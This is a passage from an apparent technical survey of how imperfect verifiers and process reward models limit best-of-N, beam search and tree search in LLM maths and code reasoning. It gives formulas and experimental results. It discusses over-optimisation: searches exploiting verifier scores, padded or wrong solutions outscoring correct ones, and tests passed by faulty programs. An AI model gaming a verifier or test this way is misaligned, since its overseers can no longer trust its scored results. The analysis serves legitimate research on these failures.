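| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

With three targets, the Hard score rose by 14.2 points and the Easy score fell by 14.0, leaving the overall score almost unchanged. The style effect shrank by about two thirds, but the model became no better at telling right from wrong. With fifteen targets, the style effect shrank by about a third and error detection stayed the same.

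Only the weights on the training pairs changed, so the experiment shows that the mix of pairs can control how strongly a reward model favours style. It doesn't prove that these pairs created the preference, because some of it may come from Gemma's earlier training, and the new weights could be offsetting that. The same weights also worked on the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 without being recalculated, and partly worked on Llama 3.1 8B, so they seem to reflect something in the data and not just a quirk of one model.

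The method was evaluated on RM-Bench, the same benchmark whose losses were used to choose its weights. On RewardBench 2, which was not used to choose the weights, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 with fifteen. The first version also became much worse at preferring helpful answers when a harmless question sounded risky. Because each weight applies to one training pair, most of this damage could be traced to a small class of pairs, and an ablation confirmed this.

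Reweighting and careful relabelling therefore had different effects. Skywork's Llama-based 8B model improved mainly by detecting errors better, though it was trained on far more data as well as better labels. The reweighted Gemma model was much less biased toward elaborate answers, but it still ranked the better-presented wrong answer first in more than 40% of Hard comparisons.

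## Theory: what verifier errors do to selection and pruning

Every verifier still makes some errors after retraining, and a search may use the verifier's scores hundreds of times on a single problem. In simple mathematical models, the damage from these errors depends heavily on which solutions get the very highest scores and on whether the search can return to a path it has rejected.

### The best-of-N ceiling

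Take a verifier that only accepts or rejects. On a given problem, let p be the share of the generator's solutions that are right, t the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts (its true positive rate), and a the share of wrong solutions that it accepts (its false positive rate). Best-of-N then picks at random among the accepted solutions. Of all the samples, a share pt are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)a are wrong and accepted. The chance that the pick is right is therefore

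pt / (pt + (1 − p)a)

This formula does not depend on the number of samples, N. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but it doesn't change the expected proportion of accepted solutions that are correct, so accuracy levels off at this value.

Suppose the verifier accepts every right solution (t = 1) and 30% of wrong ones (a = 0.3). If 20% of solutions are right, the ceiling on best-of-n accuracy is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 45%. Eight samples are enough to reach it, even though those eight include a right solution 83% of the time. On a harder problem, where only 2% of solutions are right, the ceiling is 6%. A hundred samples would include a right solution 87% of the time, but best-of-100 would still return a wrong one 94% of the time.

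The verifier multiplies the odds that a solution is right by t/a, here 3.3, and drawing more samples does not increase this factor. To reach 90% accuracy, the verifier would need a false positive rate below 2.8% on the first problem and below 0.23% on the second.

Agrawal and colleagues state the ceiling as a theorem about best-of-N. Dorner, Chen and colleagues had already derived the same formula in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025) for rejection sampling, which draws solutions one at a time and returns the first one the verifier accepts.

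The formula assumes independent samples and fixed error rates, which is reasonable for one problem but not for a whole benchmark. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.38 and half have p = 0.02. The average is still 0.2, but the average ceiling drops from 45% to 37%. Differences in the false positive rate between problems raise the average ceiling instead. If the generator repeats one mistake on each problem, the verifier might accept that mistake every time on 30% of problems and never on the rest. With p = 0.2 on every problem, the average ceiling would then be 76%. The worst case is a verifier that accepts the most wrong solutions on the problems where right ones are rarest.

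### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the ceiling in programming. Their verifier was a benchmark's standard unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and check the results. They then used a much larger set of tests to identify which accepted programs were correct. Unit tests aren't a learned verifier, but they suit this question because they produce false positives and almost no false negatives.

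Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the larger set. In many cases, a weaker model's accuracy among accepted programs was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so the weaker model couldn't match GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

The false positive rate also rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the last, because the tasks that still need another attempt are mostly the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this and fitted it to their data. In the fitted model for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table is calculated from these figures, and its last column shows how large the harm from a false positive can be, relative to the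 benefit of a correct program, before the attempt does more harm than good.

| Attempt | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| Second, if the first fails the tests | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| Third, if the first two fail the tests | 15% | 21% | 0.7 |

If the penalty for a false positive equals the benefit of a correct program, it is best to stop after two attempts. If the penalty is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average, so the best number of attempts is zero. The fitted model gives this result for almost all the language models that Stroebl and colleagues studied. They also measured the rewards directly for penalties of up to eight times the benefit. At four times, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

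The zero result assumes that the system can return no answer without penalty. Standard best-of-N always returns an answer, so it can't avoid a loss this way.

The wrong programs that passed the tests were also harder to read than the correct ones; for example, they broke the requested naming rules more often. This is the opposite of the pens example, where the wrong solution reads better. It suggests that style can sometimes be evidence of correctness. If so, a verifier trained to ignore style would lose some useful information.

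### Graded scores

Most learned verifiers give a graded score, and best-of-N picks the solution with the highest one. As N grows, accuracy can fall rather than just level off. Suppose the scores of correct solutions are normally distributed with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, and those of wrong solutions with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2. The table shows the expected highest score for each kind of solution and the probability that the top-scoring solution is correct.

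| Samples of each kind | Best right score | Best wrong score | Right solution on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 40% |

The expected best score is the average plus the standard deviation times a factor, x, that grows slowly with the number of samples. This gives 0.6 + 0.1x for right solutions and 0.3 + 0.2x for wrong ones. The two are equal when x is 3, which takes between 400 and 500 samples of each kind. With more samples, the best wrong solution is expected to outscore the best right one by a growing margin.

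Accuracy starts to fall long before the crossing. If half of all samples are correct, best-of-N accuracy rises from 50% with one sample to a peak of 87% with about ten, then drops to 72% by 200 and 40% by 2,000. This is over-optimisation, or selecting so hard for a verifier's score that true quality levels off or declines.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out the general case. If scores for right and wrong solutions are normally distributed, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually supplies the top-scoring solution as more solutions are sampled, whatever the averages are. If the standard deviations are equal, the group with the higher average does. A graded verifier's accuracy therefore approaches 100% if the standard deviations are equal and right solutions score higher on average,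 although much more slowly than a perfect verifier's would.

They also give a formula for the crossing,

exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation for right solutions, and μ₂ and σ₂ those for wrong ones. Here it gives exp(4.5), or about 90, far below the exact figure of 400 to 500. Yano and colleagues present it as a rough scale, because it replaces the factor x with √(2 log n), which is too large for small n. Neither number is a good place to stop sampling in this example, since accuracy peaks at about ten.

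Scores could plausibly vary more among wrong solutions than among correct ones. Some wrong solutions are obvious nonsense and score near the bottom, while others contain one subtle error in otherwise good reasoning. A verifier that rewards polish would widen the spread by giving the fluent ones top scores.

### Why the top of the score range matters most

The verifier in this example ranks a random correct solution above a random wrong one 91% of the time, which looks good by the usual measure. That figure averages over the whole score range, but best-of-N with many samples uses only the top of that range.

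Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this as a weighted average. Rank all of a generator's possible solutions to a problem by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the share of right solutions at rank u. The accuracy of best-of-N is then

∫ Q(u) × N uᴺ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

The formula weights all ranks equally for one sample, but for 64 samples it puts about half the weight on the top 1% of solutions. It depends only on ranks, so rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect. Accuracy can fall as N grows only if Q decreases over some range.

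A very rare fault can therefore do serious damage. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that the verifier scores above everything else, as might happen with the empty sentence that Qwen's PRM gave a perfect score. Best-of-10 would return such a solution about 1% of the time, best-of-100 10% and best-of-1,000 63%. The fault would barely change the verifier's score on a benchmark that compares random pairs.

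Dorner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the verifier's ROC curve. To draw this curve, start with a cut-off so high that the verifier accepts nothing, lower it gradually, and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under the curve is the chance that a random right solution outscores a random wrong one. For best-of-2, this area A is all that matters about the verifier, because the accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)A. As N grows, the limit depends instead on m, the slope of the curve at its starting point, where only the highest-scoring solutions pass:

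pm / (pm + 1 − p)

This is the ceiling formula again, with m in place of t/a. In the graded example the area is 0.91, but the very highest scores belong almost entirely to wrong solutions, so m is zero and accuracy tends to zero. Dorner and colleagues also prove that over-optimisation can't happen if the curve is concave, that is, if a higher-scoring solution is always more likely to be right.

Accuracy with a few samples is therefore weak evidence of accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues show that for any verifier whose limit is below 100%, another verifier could have nearly the same accuracy up to any chosen N and then tend to zero or to 100%. Similarly, on a grade-school problem with solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. The predicted curves fitted the measured ones closely, but the researchers estimated both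 from the same 1,000 responses, so the fit confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the results.

Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found few failures at the top of the score range, all of them in code generation. But 32 responses are too few to reveal a fault in the top 1%. The team also used four reward models to score 256 answers to each problem in two maths sets. Accuracy never clearly fell when the models were given both the question and the answer. When one reward model was given only the answers to competition problems, accuracy peaked at four samples and was 6 points lower at 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder did not cause a clear fall, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation.

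For these reward models, over-optimisation was uncommon at ordinary sample sizes. The theory explains how it can happen, but whether it does depends on the verifier and the size of N.

### The same average accuracy, different ceilings

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) treats selection as a transport problem. The generator spreads its probability over right and wrong solutions, and the goal of the search is to move all of it onto the right ones. The paper measures each way of doing this by the share of probability that has to move. A parameter, β, limits how far the search may shift the generator's output, and the paper tracks the gap between the search's accuracy and the best accuracy possible under that limit.

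As β rises, the gap passes through up to three stages:

1. At first, the best possible accuracy rises faster than an imperfect verifier can follow, so the gap widens.
2. The gap then narrows, but only if the verifier is strict enough to accept a smaller share of solutions than are actually right.
3. Finally, the gap stops changing. With p, t and a as before, and s = pt + (1 − p)a for the share of solutions that the verifier accepts, it settles at (1 − p) × (1 − p(t − a)/s).

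The last expression simplifies to one minus the ceiling formula. With p = 0.2, t = 1 and a = 0.3, the ceiling is 45% and the gap is 55%.

Mukherjee and colleagues say that Youden's index, t − a, sets the final level, but s matters just as much. A verifier that accepts every right solution and 30% of wrong ones has an index of 0.7, as does one that accepts 70% of right solutions and no wrong ones. Both have an average accuracy of 85% over the two kinds of solution. With p = 0.2, the first has a ceiling of 45% and the second 100%.

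On PRMBench, Qwen's PRM and GenPRM both averaged about 63% accuracy over right and wrong steps, but Qwen's PRM accepted far more steps of both kinds. If 20% of the candidate next steps are right and a search picks at random among those the verifier accepts, then by the same ceiling formula it would pick a right step 26% of the time with Qwen's PRM and 33% with GenPRM. A real search would also use the exact scores, which could change the comparison.

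### When a rejected path is gone for good

Agrawal and colleagues prove that false negatives only slow a search, which holds when the verifier has no false positives. If such a verifier rejects half of all correct solutions, every solution it accepts is still correct, and the search needs about twice as many samples to find one. The proof does not show that only false positives matter when a verifier makes both kinds of error.

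When there are some false positives, however, false negatives also lower the ceiling. In the first example, reducing t from 1 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 45% to 29%, as much as doubling a would. The claim holds for resampling only when false positives are rare enough to ignore.

A search that permanently deletes paths can't recover valid ones that the verifier wrongly rejects. Suppose that at each step of a beam search, the verifier's scores have a 5% chance of making it discard every remaining valid path. The chance that a valid path survives is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten steps and about 36% after twenty. Coverage can't exceed these figures, even if the finished solutions are checked perfectly.

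A search can lose terse correct solutions like the one for the pens even if the verifier accepts all their steps. Terse solutions have fewer steps at which they can be cut, but this advantage disappears if the risk at each step is high enough. A two-step solution with a 20% risk of being cut at each step has a 64% chance of surviving, about the same as a ten-step solution with a 5% risk at each step.

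Rerunning the whole search helps if the valid path was lost by chance. At least one of three independent ten-step runs would keep a valid path 94% of the time. If the verifier consistently scores terse steps lower, each run will tend to lose them in the same way.

Even small verifier errors can build up when a search never backtracks. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is valid. The verifier should score a and b equally, but it overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%. A sampler that follows its scores picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, that gives about 5,240 a's, while an unbiased sampler would give 5,000, plus or minus about 50, so the two are easy to tell apart. Every string is still valid, so the accumulated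 bias changes the mix of outputs but doesn't reduce accuracy.

In another of their examples, the verifier's scores arrive one step late. A late score can't help choose the next step, but it can show that the previous one was a mistake. A search that never goes back gets no benefit from this. Their method, VGB, moves through the tree at random, sometimes backward, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the verifier. They prove that, for a broad class of verifier errors, VGB keeps errors from building up as solutions get longer. The strongest guarantee requires an exact check of finished solutions. Such a check would remove the problem in the pens example, where the same verifier also makes the final choice. The simplest version of the error condition also limits the ratio between each score and the true value, so the verifier can't give a valid path a score of zero.

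### Over-optimisation in PRM-guided search

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, model the search step by step. They assume that a PRM's score for a partial solution is the sum of three parts:

score = true value + bias + noise

The bias is fixed for each partial solution and can't exceed a set bound. The noise is independent for each candidate and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Neither the bound nor σ increases at later steps, because a path should be easier to judge as it gets closer to the final answer.

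Suppose the search keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, and that the candidates include v valid paths and d dead ends, from which the right answer is out of reach. Let Γ be the largest lead that any valid path has over any dead end, counting true value and bias but not noise. The theorem states that, for any number λ,

chance of keeping a dead end ≥ Φ(λ/σ)ᵛ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ᵈ]

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The first factor is the chance that every valid path has noise below λ. The second is the chance that at least one dead end has noise above Γ + λ. If both happen, that dead end has overcome the largest possible lead and must have the top score. The noise is independent, so the two chances multiply. The inequality holds for every λ, so we can choose the value that gives the strongest bound.

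With two valid paths, fourteen dead ends and a lead of one σ for each valid path, the bound is 30%. This is cautious, since the exact chance of keeping a dead end is about 56%. If fluent writing raises the score of every dead end by half a σ, the lead shrinks to half a σ and the bound rises to 47%. A modest bonus for style can therefore make keeping a dead end much more likely when valid paths are already outnumbered.

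A second theorem adds the chance that the generator proposes no valid step at all, and a corollary combines the risks across all the steps of a solution. If every step has at least a 5% risk, at most 60% of searches survive ten steps, as in the earlier calculation. With the 30% bound at every step, at most 3% survive.

A wider beam makes the search less likely to lose every valid path. If it keeps four paths, at least four dead ends must outscore all the valid ones. In the example without a style bonus, this lowers the bound on the chance of losing every valid path from 30% to about 7% per step, and raises the bound on the chance that one survives ten such steps from 3% to about 50%.

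The theorem doesn't show that a larger search must do worse. Doubling the candidates to four valid paths and 28 dead ends lowers the bound from 30% to 25%. This agrees with Gui and colleagues' proof that independent, normally distributed errors never make best-of-N worse as N grows. In this model, a decline with more samples must have another cause, such as a bias that favours dead ends or a growing share of dead ends among the candidates. The risk grows with depth because the search has more chances to fail. The theorem doesn't show that later steps are individually riskier, since the noise never increases.

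Joo and Klabjan describe their analysis as the first mathematical treatment, to their knowledge, of over-optimisation in PRM-guided search. Rohatgi and colleagues had already proved that step-level errors can build up, but for methods that use the verifier's scores to sample candidates instead of keeping the highest-scoring ones.

Assuming independent noise probably makes a wide beam look safer than it is. Four rewordings of the same bad idea are likely to get similar scores, so one misjudgment by the PRM could fill the whole beam with them. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that their noise model leaves out such shared errors, and they designed their search method to address them by favouring dissimilar paths.

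## Search experiments: best-of-N, beam search and tree search with imperfect verifiers

Experiments with real generators and verifiers have found both problems that the mathematical models predict, though not in every case. Accuracy reaches a limit or declines, and search discards valid paths. Few of these experiments examined why a verifier ranked a wrong path first, so most can't show whether it favored the path's style or failed to detect its errors.

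### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, one of the earliest studies of learned verifiers, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6B-parameter verifier on GSM8K solutions marked right or wrong by their final answers. Choosing among 100 solutions with this verifier let a 6B generator slightly outperform a 175B generator that wrote only one. Accuracy increased with up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger samples eventually include solutions that fool the verifier.

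Letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer improved the results further. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 (1%) of 3,200. Voting helps only if the right solutions near the top agree with one another more than the wrong ones do, so the wrong solutions that the verifier ranked highly probably gave a variety of answers.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They take this as a sign that the verifier may rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. This is weak evidence, because a larger generator writes more correct solutions, which would make almost any verifier look better.

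In *Rewarding Curse*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used two Skywork verifiers, an outcome reward model and a PRM, to choose among up to 128 solutions to competition problems. Accuracy levelled off at about 50 solutions instead of falling, while coverage kept rising. As the sample grew, the chosen answers to some problems still changed from right to wrong, more often than under a majority vote.

For each problem, Li and colleagues also took the highest-scoring wrong solution and counted how many samples shared its answer, which was usually fewer than five. They conclude that reward models overrate unusual wrong answers, which are rarely covered in the models' training pairs. But on an easy problem nearly all wrong answers are rare, so the highest-scoring one will be rare however the verifier scores them. A comparison with wrong solutions drawn at random would have shown whether the reward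 models overrate unusual answers.

The temperature test is more convincing. Raising the temperature makes a generator's word choices more random. As the temperature rose, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily, while majority voting and coverage held up until it passed about 0.9. The generator was therefore still producing correct solutions, but the verifier had more trouble picking them out of a more varied set.

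### What over-optimised solutions look like

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. Beam search was clearly better on small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind.

Some of its solutions ended with repetitive steps that added nothing. In one example, 4 daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the question is how many daps equal 42 baps. The PRM's score rose from 0.21 at the first step to 0.92 when the solution stated the right answer, 40. The solution then continued with lines such as "And we're done!", most of which scored about 0.9.

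This padding can occur even if the PRM doesn't reward style. The PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and a closing remark after the answer doesn't change that chance, so the search can keep adding such remarks without losing much score.

Other solutions were far too short, with only one or two steps. A verifier's preference for long or elaborate text can't explain these, so over-optimisation doesn't push solutions toward a single style. The pens example shows one way a verifier can fail, and a search strong enough to exploit the scores will find others.

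The source of a PRM's training data also affected how easily selection could exploit it. Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on PRM800K and found that even best-of-N could exploit it easily. They suspect this happened because the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4, while the PRM had to score solutions from PaLM 2. For their main experiments, they trained the PRM on PaLM 2's own completions.

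Lookahead search, which scores a step by writing out the next few steps, generally did worse than the other methods on the same budget. Snell and colleagues offer two explanations: looking three steps ahead leaves enough budget for only a quarter as many paths, and a stronger search exploits the PRM more. The comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### Easy problems and hard problems

Beam search hurt accuracy mainly on easy problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two levels, beam search consistently did better than best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

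Their explanation is that the PRM already scores most solutions to easy problems correctly, so further optimisation mainly amplifies whatever irrelevant features it has learned to reward. On harder problems the generator rarely finds a correct solution on its own, so even imperfect guidance helps. When they chose the search method separately for each difficulty level, 16 solutions per problem gave nearly the accuracy that best-of-N reached with 64. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to estimate how hard each problem is.

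Li and colleagues similarly found that majority voting did better than best-of-32 with a verifier on easy problems but worse on hard ones. Monte Carlo tree search showed the same pattern when the verifier chose its final answer.

However, much of this result follows from how they defined difficulty. They counted a problem as easiest if the generator solved it in more than eight of ten attempts. A vote among 32 solutions will almost never fail on such a problem, so a verifier can at best match it. They counted a problem as hardest if the generator solved it at most once in ten attempts, and there the vote will usually fail. Almost any imperfect but useful verifier would lose to voting on the easiest problems and beat it on the hardest. Snell and colleagues' result doesn't have this weakness, because it shows that beam search gets worse on a fixed set of problems as its budget increases.

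### Valid paths that beam search deleted

Yu and colleagues measured how much coverage beam search loses compared with repeated sampling, in which the generator makes independent attempts without a verifier. They trained two 7B generators, based on Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and tested them on GSM8K and MATH. Value models guided some of the beam searches, and PRMs trained on the Math-Shepherd labels guided the others.

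The experiment compared the methods at equal numbers of complete solutions. This favored beam search, which sampled eight candidates per path at every step, or 256 candidates per step to finish with 32 solutions.

The table shows beam search's coverage minus repeated sampling's, in percentage points, for the DeepSeekMath generator at each of the five difficulty levels of MATH.

| Verifier | Complete solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
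|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Beam search did better at every difficulty level when each method produced one solution, but worse at every level when each produced 32. On GSM8K it trailed by about 10 points with a value model and 5 with a PRM. The overall pattern was the same with the Mistral generator. The gap widened on unfamiliar problems. When Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems out of the training data, beam search with the value model trailed by 32.8 points on that level, up from 23.9.

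Beam search is at a disadvantage when measured by coverage, because its 32 final solutions may all descend from a few early steps, whereas 32 independent attempts can each try a different approach. Higher coverage is also useful only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, can pick out the right solution. When a learned verifier makes the final choice, a search with lower coverage could still return the right answer more often.

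To find out where the searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete every partial solution 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They counted a path as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by a value model, at some step the beam contained at least one valid path but the search kept none. In the rest, at some step the generator proposed no valid path.

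These shares may overstate how much the value model contributes to failures on hard problems. Suppose all 64 candidates at some step have the same 2% chance of leading to the right answer. With 16 completions each, about 28% of them will look valid by luck. A search that keeps any eight of the 64 then has a 7.5% chance of keeping none that look valid, which would count as a selection failure even though no candidate was better than another.

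Another result is harder to explain by chance. As Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidate first steps to 256, more problems had at least one valid path, but the verifier's success at keeping a valid path barely rose, levelled off or fell. The extra candidates included more valid paths, but also more invalid ones that could outscore them.

### When near-random selection works better

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of relying less on the value model. The first method draws eight paths at random, with probability proportional to exp(score / T), instead of keeping the eight that score highest. The scores strongly affect the draw when the temperature T is low and have little effect when it is high. The second method completes each partial solution once, scores the result with the same value model, and uses that score alone or mixed with the partial solution's score.

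The table shows how much each method changed the selection success rate, in percentage points. A selection succeeds if it keeps at least one valid path. For the last two columns, the training data did not include the level being tested.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, left out | Level 5, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, T = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random draw, T = 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
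| Random draw, T = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Half original score, half completed score | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Completed score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

In the third row, scores lie between 0 and 1 and T is 10, so the best possible path is only 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the worst. This nearly random selection still kept a valid path more often than taking the value model's top eight did.

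The eight highest-scoring paths may be near copies of one another, so they succeed or fail together. Eight random paths are more varied, and one valid path among them is enough. The gain may therefore come more from variety than from ignoring bad scores, so it doesn't show that the value model judges single paths worse than chance.

It is also unclear how much either method would help a complete search, because the measurements cover single selections, not the share of problems solved. Choosing at random at every step would remove the early advantage that guidance gave beam search when it produced only one solution.

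The study shows that these verifiers misrank paths, but it doesn't show that fluency is the reason, because Yu and colleagues did not compare the wording of the deleted and surviving paths. The value models could have rewarded style, missed errors or made poor predictions about unfinished solutions. Yu and colleagues suspect that the PRMs misranked paths because some step labels in the training data were noisy or missing.

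### Tree search compared with best-of-N

If deletion were the main problem, a search that can return to earlier paths should do better. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several such methods with best-of-8 on 23 sets of maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored them. The table gives average accuracy, the number of tokens generated and the share of searches that reached a final answer.

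| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens (millions) | Reached an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last step score | 72.7 | 82 | 98.2 |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4 | 82 | 98.2 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 | 56 | 97.9 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 | 187 | 98.2 |
| Beam search, 4 paths | 71.9 | 210 | 96.5 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 | 97.8 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 | 652 | 52.7 |

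None of the search methods beat best-of-8. Greedy search, which keeps one path and adds the highest-scoring next step, did no better with 20 candidates to choose from than with 6, so higher-scoring steps were evidently not always better ones. Cinquin and colleagues also tested a method that samples next steps until the expected improvement in the score no longer justifies another sample. It reached 71.4% at best.

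Best-first search did badly mainly because it often failed to finish. It returns to an old alternative whenever a new step scores even slightly lower, so it can use up its whole budget on the beginnings of solutions. Multiplying the scores by a factor that favours longer paths raised the share of finished searches only to 57.1%.

One set of science and maths questions pulls down Monte Carlo tree search's average. Tree search scored 31.7% on that set, while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. On the other 22 sets, tree search averages 73.0%, against 72.6% for best-of-8, which is a small gain for eleven times as many tokens.

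At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, but best-of-8 selection with the PRM solved about 7 percentage points fewer. It beat a simple vote by only 1.3 points.

Cinquin and colleagues blame the PRM's unreliable scoring of unfinished solutions. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. They describe the scores as less reliable with greater reasoning depth, but the less reliable scores were those of early steps, far from the answer.

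Part of this drop would occur even with a perfect verifier, because an early step leaves the outcome open. If V is the true chance of success and p its average, the correlation between V and the eventual outcome is

standard deviation of V / √(p(1 − p))

If half of all early paths have a 30% chance of success and half have a 70% chance, the standard deviation of V is 0.2 and its correlation with the final outcome is only 0.4. The measured 0.37 therefore doesn't prove that the PRM misjudged the early steps. It does explain why methods that choose between early steps have less information than best-of-N, which scores complete solutions.

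The mismatch between correctness and value may also matter here, since Qwen's PRM was trained to find wrong steps, not to judge whether a correct step helps reach the answer.

Li and colleagues got a very different result with Qwen2.5-3B as the generator and Skywork's 7B PRM. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 78.2 | 46.2 |
| Majority vote | 82.8 | 64.2 |
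| Best-of-N | 86.8 | 61.2 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| Beam search | 94.6 | 72.6 |

Beam search guided by a process reward model (PRM) beat best-of-N by more than 11 points on MATH, even though the same PRM was worse than voting at choosing among complete solutions. The PRM's guidance during search must have led the generator to produce better solutions than it would have produced alone.

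Two differences between the studies might explain the disagreement. First, the 3B generator was much weaker, and Snell and colleagues' results suggest that guidance helps most where the generator often fails. In Cinquin and colleagues' study, best-of-8 already solved 88.2% of MATH problems. Second, the Skywork PRM predicts whether a path will succeed, which is the information a search needs. Swapping the two PRMs while keeping the same generator would show which difference matters more.

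Li and colleagues used their findings to design a search method. It samples complete solutions and, if they give few different answers, which suggests an easy problem, returns the majority answer. Otherwise it groups the solutions by answer, adds up the scores in each group, and restarts from the early steps of the best solution in each of the top groups. With the process reward model, the method reached 75.6% on MATH, 3 points above beam search. With the outcome reward model, it beat the next best method by 3.2 points on MATH but scored a point below Monte Carlo tree search on GSM8K.

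### How accurate a verifier tree search needs

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, controlled the verifier's accuracy. Their generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for two sets of questions, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K problems. A simulated verifier scored each program by comparing its result with the right one. With probability 1 − τ, it then reversed the score, so that a perfect program got 0 instead of 1.

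For programs that are either right or wrong, τ is also the probability of ranking a right program above a wrong one. Both scores are left unchanged with probability τ², which gives the correct order. Exactly one is reversed with probability 2τ(1 − τ), which gives a tie, and breaking ties at random gives the correct order half the time. The total probability is τ² + τ(1 − τ) = τ.

Tree search did worse than best-of-5 when τ was 0.8 or lower. Its accuracy rose sharply at 0.9, where it began to overtake best-of-5. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it completed many partial programs before scoring them. Chen and colleagues conclude that tree search needs a verifier with at least 90% accuracy.

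Tests with real verifiers suggest that 90% accuracy isn't always enough for tree search to beat best-of-5. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked 90.0% of pairs correctly on Spider when its input included whether each query ran and what it returned. Tree search with this verifier solved only 66.0% of the questions, compared with 67.0% for best-of-5. On Bird, where the verifier's accuracy was 89.2%, tree search led best-of-5 by 0.4 points.

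The simulated mistakes were probably easier to overcome than real ones, because each reversal was independent, while a real verifier tends to repeat its mistakes on similar queries. The search also creates new candidates, and the verifier may be less accurate on those than on the fixed pairs used to test it.

Chen and colleagues examined the 61 cases in which, using the best verifiers, best-of-5 selected a correct program but tree search selected a wrong one. In 35 of them, the verifier had scored a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, the search had stopped before finding a correct program. Better scores alone would not have fixed those 26 cases, which needed a longer or more varied search.

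### Explanations that outscored working programs

Chen and colleagues also tested a third method, iterative correction, which gives the clearest sign of wording misleading a search. The generator revises a complete program, the verifier scores the revisions, and the highest-scoring one goes into the next round. On the GSM8K problems, CodeLlama-13B often failed to return a corrected program as instructed. Instead, it copied the old one and added explanations and correction steps in ordinary language.

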